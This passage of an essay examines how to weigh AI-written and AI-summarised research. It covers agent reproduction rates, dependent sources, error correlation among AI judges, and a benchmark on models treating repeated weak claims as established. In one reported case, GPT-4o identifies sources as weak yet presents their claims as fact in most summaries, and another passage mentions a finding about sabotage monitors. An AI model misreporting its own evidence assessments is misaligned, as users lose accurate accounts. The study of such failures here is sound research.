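Machine learning papers, which are closer to AI safety, are harder to reproduce. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best agent tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers whose authors had released the code, data and model weights. The rate fell to 27% for papers without weights, because the agent had to train the model first, and to 12% for papers without code. Stronger agents would probably do better. Authors can still make their work easier to check by releasing all three, which is a better sign of reliability than good prose because it exposes them to being proved wrong.

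An agent's failure to reproduce a result is much weaker evidence than its success. Suppose, in another invented example, that an agent reproduces 45% of sound findings and 5% of unsound ones. A success multiplies the odds by 9, as before, and raises a reader's confidence in the finding from 52% to 91%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.95 and lowers that confidence only to 38%, since the agent fails on most sound papers too. A person should check why the agent failed before anyone calls the paper false.

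A decisive check may be impossible for experiments on closed models and for arguments about what a test measures. When it is, who takes responsibility for the claim matters most.

### When several sources agree

Readers who can't check a claim often count how many sources make it. Goldman gives two examples of how this can go wrong. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. A rumour is no more credible after a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same place.

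Goldman derives this from Bayes' rule. If X believes a claim and Y then agrees, the reader should multiply the odds by

P(Y agrees if X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees if X believes it and it is false)

A blind follower of X always agrees, so the ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change. The same goes for someone who repeats 80% of X's claims regardless of their truth, since 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. If Y repeats 80% of X's true claims but only 40% of the false ones, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right.

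Other philosophers give more weight to the number of sources that agree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that dependent opinions can add support, that Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption, and that siding with the larger number of experts is sometimes reasonable. Jennifer Lackey's objection, as Barnett presents it in *Belief Dependence*, can be illustrated by a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If he double-checked it, or at least made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that the answer is right.

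Goldman's ratio can accommodate Lackey's example, because a student who checks before copying is more likely to copy a correct answer than a wrong one. The practical disagreement is about how often people check. Authorship matters here too, because a study's inclusion in a survey is mild evidence in its favour if the survey was written by a specialist who leaves out weak studies, but almost none if a program summarised whatever its search returned. A reader who doesn't know which of them wrote the survey can't tell how much evidence its agreement adds.

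Sources can also be dependent when nobody has copied anything. Barnett imagines one person who tells a chicken's sex from its head movements and millions who tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. The one person judges a chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. Since everyone who used the strut was bound to agree, Barnett concludes that their opinions count as one and the odds are even. Results from ten research teams that measure deception with the same flawed dataset would likewise count as roughly one.

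Most sources are neither fully dependent nor fully independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish to measure partial dependence:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of sources is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is the number of independent sources whose average would have the same variance. If each source's error has variance σ², the average of n independent sources has variance σ²/n, but with correlated errors it is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry the weight of 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Adding more sources with the same correlation can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

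Researchers have measured ρ for panels of AI judges, models that label or grade text. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined a panel of ten. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data.

| Study | AI judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
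| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A correlation of 0.5 between judges is somewhat high for a mixed panel but realistic for similar models. *SynthAVE* measured 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges, depending on the dataset. People's errors also overlap, but less. On Kohli's main dataset, the effective number of human annotators was 5.8.

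Agreement between models is still a strong hint that they are right, but it shouldn't be treated as near-certainty. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation ρ for preprints, surveys and forum posts on AI safety, so readers can't use the formula to calculate exactly how much to discount them. But the formula shows that when the correlation is moderate, a long list of sources provides little more evidence than a short one.

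### What AI research assistants should do

An assistant should trace each claim to its original study, merge the pages that only repeat it, and count the studies that remain. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether twelve models account for this kind of repetition. They invented 100 claims, such as that "Veramoor" was founded in 1204, so that no model could already know the answers. For each claim, the model received five pages that all depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. In 96 matched cases, at least two independent primary records supported the claim.

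The researchers also ran a stricter test in which they wrote every page in the same neutral way and changed only two citations, so that the pages led back to either one origin or two. The table gives the share of claims that seven of the models presented as established fact:

| Model | One weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
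| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to do very well in the first two columns, but it was mostly reacting to wording that revealed which source was weak. Without that wording, it accepted 68% of the claims with a single origin. Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus 4.8 responded strongly to the citations themselves. The neutral pages are probably the better guide to research papers, whose authors rarely admit to guessing. Newer models may do better.

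Some models could recognise that a source was weak and still present its claim as established. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak cases. It then summarised the pages and answered from its summary alone, and 76 of those answers presented the claim as established. When the researchers attached GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary as a label, the number fell to 3. Showing GPT-4o-mini an explicit map of who cited whom was less effective than giving it the conclusion that followed from the map. It presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established when it had the map, and none when it had the conclusion.

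For assistants that have one model read the sources and another write the answer, Jiao and colleagues recommend that a capable model judge the sources once and pass on its verdict in a fixed form. With correct verdicts from Opus 4.8, four cheaper models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. But when a poor labeller wrongly marked weak sources as independent, the cheaper models presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. Developers would therefore have to audit the model that issues the verdicts.

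The experiment was simpler than real research. The models didn't have to search for anything, the citations were all visible, and each answer concerned a single claim. In practice, an assistant would often have to infer, perhaps from similar wording and the dates, that a forum post had taken its claim from a survey.

Assistants also shouldn't rely on a source's prestige when its authorship is uncertain. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts from invented sources. Most models favored claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Those preferences could themselves be a problem in AI safety,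 because a careful researcher's forum post may be better evidence than a newspaper article about it.

Tracing claims also depends on how authors cite. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that every factual statement in a machine-written paper be traceable to a publication, dataset, recorded experiment, executable analysis or formal proof, and that the paper cite the original study rather than a review where appropriate. This would help with the invented finding about sabotage monitors, which reached the user as three sources although only one preprint had data.

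The assistant should also report what it checked and what it didn't. For that finding, it could say that it read the full preprint but not the code and found no independent rerun. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) suggests measuring whether an assistant's claims are traceable, whether the sources support them, whether it shows conflicts between sources, and whether a person can check the answer faster than redoing the work. The speed of checking is the easiest of these to overlook, but it matters because few users will read a list of forty caveats, even an accurate one.

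An assistant should never use a detector score to decide whether a claim is true. At most, the score can help it decide what to check first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector flags 45% of unsound papers and 30% of sound ones. A flag would lower a reader's confidence that a paper is sound from 40% to 31%, and one successful rerun would then raise it to 80%. An assistant that reports only the flag leaves out the more useful evidence. It would also be a mistake to treat a low score as proof that a paper is sound.

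No experiment seems to have tested whether people make better decisions when an assistant reports what it didn't check. In a simple trial, researchers could give two groups the same question, tell only one group what the assistant didn't check, and count how many people in each group accept a claim known to be false.

### What research organisations should do

An organisation can't check everything it reads, so it should choose what to check according to the stakes. The finding at 52% confidence has a 48% chance of being unsound. If a rerun costs $2,000 and exposes 90% of unsound findings, it has about a 43% chance of preventing a mistake, so it is worth paying for when acting on a false result would waste more than about $4,600. This calculation ignores the harm of abandoning a sound finding because its rerun failed. The expense would be justified if a researcher were about to spend six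 months on the finding, but not if a newsletter were only going to mention it in passing.

Staff should open the works behind any claim that matters to a decision. Similarly, the May 2026 edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* advises researchers to verify cited sources, factual claims and the content of summaries, according to HU Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*. This advice addresses a real problem, since Baethge and Jergas found that medical papers often misrepresent their sources. It is unknown whether the guidelines have changed what researchers do.

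For a long report, staff could open every source behind the main conclusions and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. If 30 random citations are all accurate, the true error rate could still be about 11%.

When a plan depends on one experiment, someone should rerun that experiment, preferably with new code or new data. An AI agent can make the first attempt. If the agent gets the same result, a person still has to ask whether the experiment could have come out differently if the claim were false.

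Organisations should also keep records of how they used AI. Four bodies that oversee evidence reviews in medicine, social policy and environmental science ask for human oversight of AI and full reporting of any use that makes or suggests judgements, in their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Requiring full reporting for these uses is sensible because a model that decides which studies to exclude can change a conclusion, while one that corrects spelling usually can't. The record should include the model's version, the task, the logs and the name of whoever checked the output.

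*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that a venue test a submission system that records AI use in machine-readable form and publishes the record. It also calls for every scholarly AI tool to come with a short statement of its intended use, measured performance and known limitations. Both are still proposals, and a record of AI use wouldn't prove that the work was sound. It would mainly help someone who doubts a result know where to look.

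Finally, a named person should answer for each important claim. Cochrane, one of the four bodies, already holds authors accountable for their use of AI. But that accountability covers a whole review, and six people can sign a report while each assumes that one of the others opened the logs. A short internal list could give each main claim, the person responsible for it and what that person checked. The list would take little effort to make and would come close to the testimony that TsviBT wants, but no published trial seems to show that it reduces errors, and people might sign it as carelessly as they sign papers.

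### Who bears the cost of caution

Giving less weight to model-written text would most disadvantage people who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43.0% to 89.3% after adopting language models, depending on the preprint server. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 23.7% to 46.2%. Some of the extra papers may be poor, but much of the difference probably comes from time people no longer spend struggling with English.

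Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI assistance is about three times as common in biomedical papers from South Korea as in those from Britain. A reader who could spot every such paper and halved its odds of being right would penalise South Korean researchers about three times as often as British ones, mostly for something that doesn't affect their results. Readers can avoid much of this by dropping the discount once they have looked at the evidence itself. Organisations that ask staff to record AI use should make sure that nobody is penalised merely for recording it, or the records will soon be useless.

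Relying on track records has a similar effect on newcomers, who have none. Direct checks help newcomers more than established authors. In the earlier example, one successful check raised confidence in the unknown author's finding by 50 percentage points, compared with 40 for the established author's. But a check is hard to get, since people mostly rerun results that are already famous.

An organisation could reserve some of its reruns for randomly chosen papers by authors it has never heard of. A few of those authors would gain a record they couldn't otherwise have built, and the organisation would learn how often such papers hold up. It could then replace the invented 25% in the example with a measured figure, which might be considerably higher.
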